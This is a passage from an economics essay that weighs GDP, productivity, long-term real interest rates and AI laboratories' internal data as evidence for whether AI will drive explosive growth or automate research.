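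In Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030 and about a tenth of a point to unemployment. Effects this small would be strong evidence for slow diffusion if agents could already do most office work. Executives seem to expect similarly small effects. In a survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, they predicted on average that AI would raise their firms' productivity by 1.4 per cent over three years.

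An investment boom can raise GDP by itself, so productivity in the industries that use AI is better evidence than GDP. A large jump in productivity across many of those industries within a few years would be very hard to reconcile with slow diffusion.

### The interest-rate test

Financial markets may show what investors expect before any of these changes happen. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argued that long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise a great deal if investors expected transformative AI. People who expect to be ten times richer in twenty years have little reason to save for then and may want to borrow now, and people who expect AI to kill everyone have no reason to save either. In both cases fewer people want to lend, so borrowers have to offer higher interest rates.

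A simple version of the theory is

*r* = ρ + δ + γ*g*.

Here *r* is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1 per cent, γ is 1 and there is no risk of extinction, growth of 2 per cent a year implies a real interest rate of 3 per cent. Growth of 30 per cent, which Chow and colleagues use as their threshold, implies a rate of 31 per cent.

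Share prices are harder to interpret. Faster growth would raise companies' future profits, but higher interest rates would make those profits worth less today, and a risk of extinction would lower share prices.

Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates using inflation-linked government bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. When real rates were higher, growth over the next 10, 15 or 20 years tended to be faster. They got similar results when they calculated real rates using professional forecasts of inflation from 89 countries. However, the periods overlap, so there are fewer independent observations than there seem to be. Also, none of the four countries with inflation-linked bonds came near 30 per cent growth.

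When Chow and colleagues first set out the argument in an online post, 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong. Rates have since risen. TipsWatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) reports that an auction of inflation-linked American bonds in August 2026 produced the highest 30-year real yield in nearly 25 years. It also lists a ten-year auction at 2.653 per cent, the highest in nearly 18 years. But a 30-year bond paid 3.465 per cent in October 2001, so AI isn't needed to explain a rate near 3 per cent.

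Such rates show that bond investors do not confidently expect explosive growth soon, but they could still think it possible. Suppose investors see a 10 per cent chance that growth will jump from 2 to 30 per cent in ten years' time and stay there. Under the formula, a bond that pays out in thirty years would be worth almost nothing today if they were sure of the jump, so a 10 per cent chance lowers its price by about 10 per cent. Spread over thirty years, that raises the interest rate only from 3 to about 3.35 per cent. Even a 50 per cent chance would raise it only to 5.3 per cent.

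A change of a third of a point in real interest rates is hard to attribute to AI, because other events also move rates. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* shows jumps in real yields after the American "Liberation Day" tariff announcement and after the start of the US-Iran war. A Reuters column reports that the Institute of International Finance and Barclays expect successful AI to raise real rates, because companies will want to invest more. But Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, find that AI news doesn't explain the recent increase.

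Christensen and Rudebusch studied the natural rate, the short-term real interest rate that would remain once temporary shocks had passed. Many estimates of it have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. But over the three-day windows around AI model releases, their four estimates each fell by 0.23 to 0.35 points in total. News about government budgets accounted for about a fifth of the increase since 2020, and they call the rest a puzzle.

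*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) found a similar fall around 30 major releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on some long-term bonds dropped by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner. In the simplest model, lower yields mean that investors expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, which seems an odd response to good news about AI.

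Open models complicate this further. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that yields rose by about a tenth of a percentage point around the typical release of a model that anyone can download. The combined effect of open and closed releases was hard to distinguish from zero.

Yields could fall for several reasons even if investors expect faster growth. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* suggests that AI would make government debt safer by improving public finances. Most of the gains might also go to shareholders, while people who hold safe bonds expect to be worse off and save more. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent while the risk-free rate falls to nearly zero. In an earlier model by Maresca (2025), expectations of transformative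 AI push rates up.

Even when it is clear that expectations of faster growth would raise interest rates, the size of the rise is uncertain. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) infers expected long-term growth of about 7 per cent a year from technology companies' spending plans. But in its model, that growth is so risky that people still want safe savings, so the risk-free rate rises by only about half a percentage point.

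The level of interest rates is useful evidence that markets don't confidently expect explosive growth, but small movements in rates are weak evidence about AI. Rates also don't show where any growth comes from, because automated research and automated office work could both raise them.

### What laboratories could publish

Some of the most useful evidence is inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask them for data that would bear directly on the disputes about AI research:

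- **Research spending by input**, divided among staff, data, computing for experiments and computing for running AI researchers. This would help to show whether experiments limit progress.
- **Growth in algorithmic efficiency**, including how much computing companies have used to train models since 2024. This would separate better research from bigger computers. Measurements at several model sizes would also show whether new methods work only at large scale.
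- **The share of technical advances made by AI.** This would show how far research still depends on people, which the share of code written by AI does not.

The share of a laboratory's research budget spent on running AI researchers would be especially revealing. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from older research that a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index has about the same effect as having 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. If a laboratory spends a fifth of its research budget on running them, that gain raises its total research effort by only 3 to 6 per cent. To reach the 15 per cent threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, it would have to spend at least half.

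Even the paper's estimate of 9 per cent would require a share between 30 and 60 per cent, but according to the same paper, the actual share is probably still low. The 9 per cent estimate is probably too high unless one extra point is worth more than the older research suggests. This reasoning assumes that companies divide their budgets sensibly.

Cunningham and colleagues would ideally measure how far researchers can make up for scarce computing by giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing. As a cheaper alternative, they suggest asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. But if the two inputs are equally important, doubling one raises output by 33 per cent at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and by 41 per cent at an elasticity of 1, a difference few managers could detect. Asking about ten times as many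 researchers would be more informative, since output would rise 1.8-fold in the first case and 3.2-fold in the second, though managers would have even less experience of such a change.

To settle the dispute between broad automation and slow diffusion, economists need records of which tasks firms give to AI, linked to what those firms produce. If output rose soon after firms handed over whole tasks, the main obstacle would be what AI can do, but if it rose only after they had reorganised, the diffusion view would gain support.

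Of the figures companies have published, Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, from September 2026, comes closest to measuring the share of advances made by AI, but it tracks the share of work that Claude leads. METR's heavily redacted assessment in November added an outside estimate of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's progress.

Chan and colleagues call companies' voluntary reporting incomplete and uneven, and suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report standard indicators to outside auditors. Companies would have to report often. If AI progress became ten times as fast, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks, and an annual report could arrive long after the acceleration had begun.
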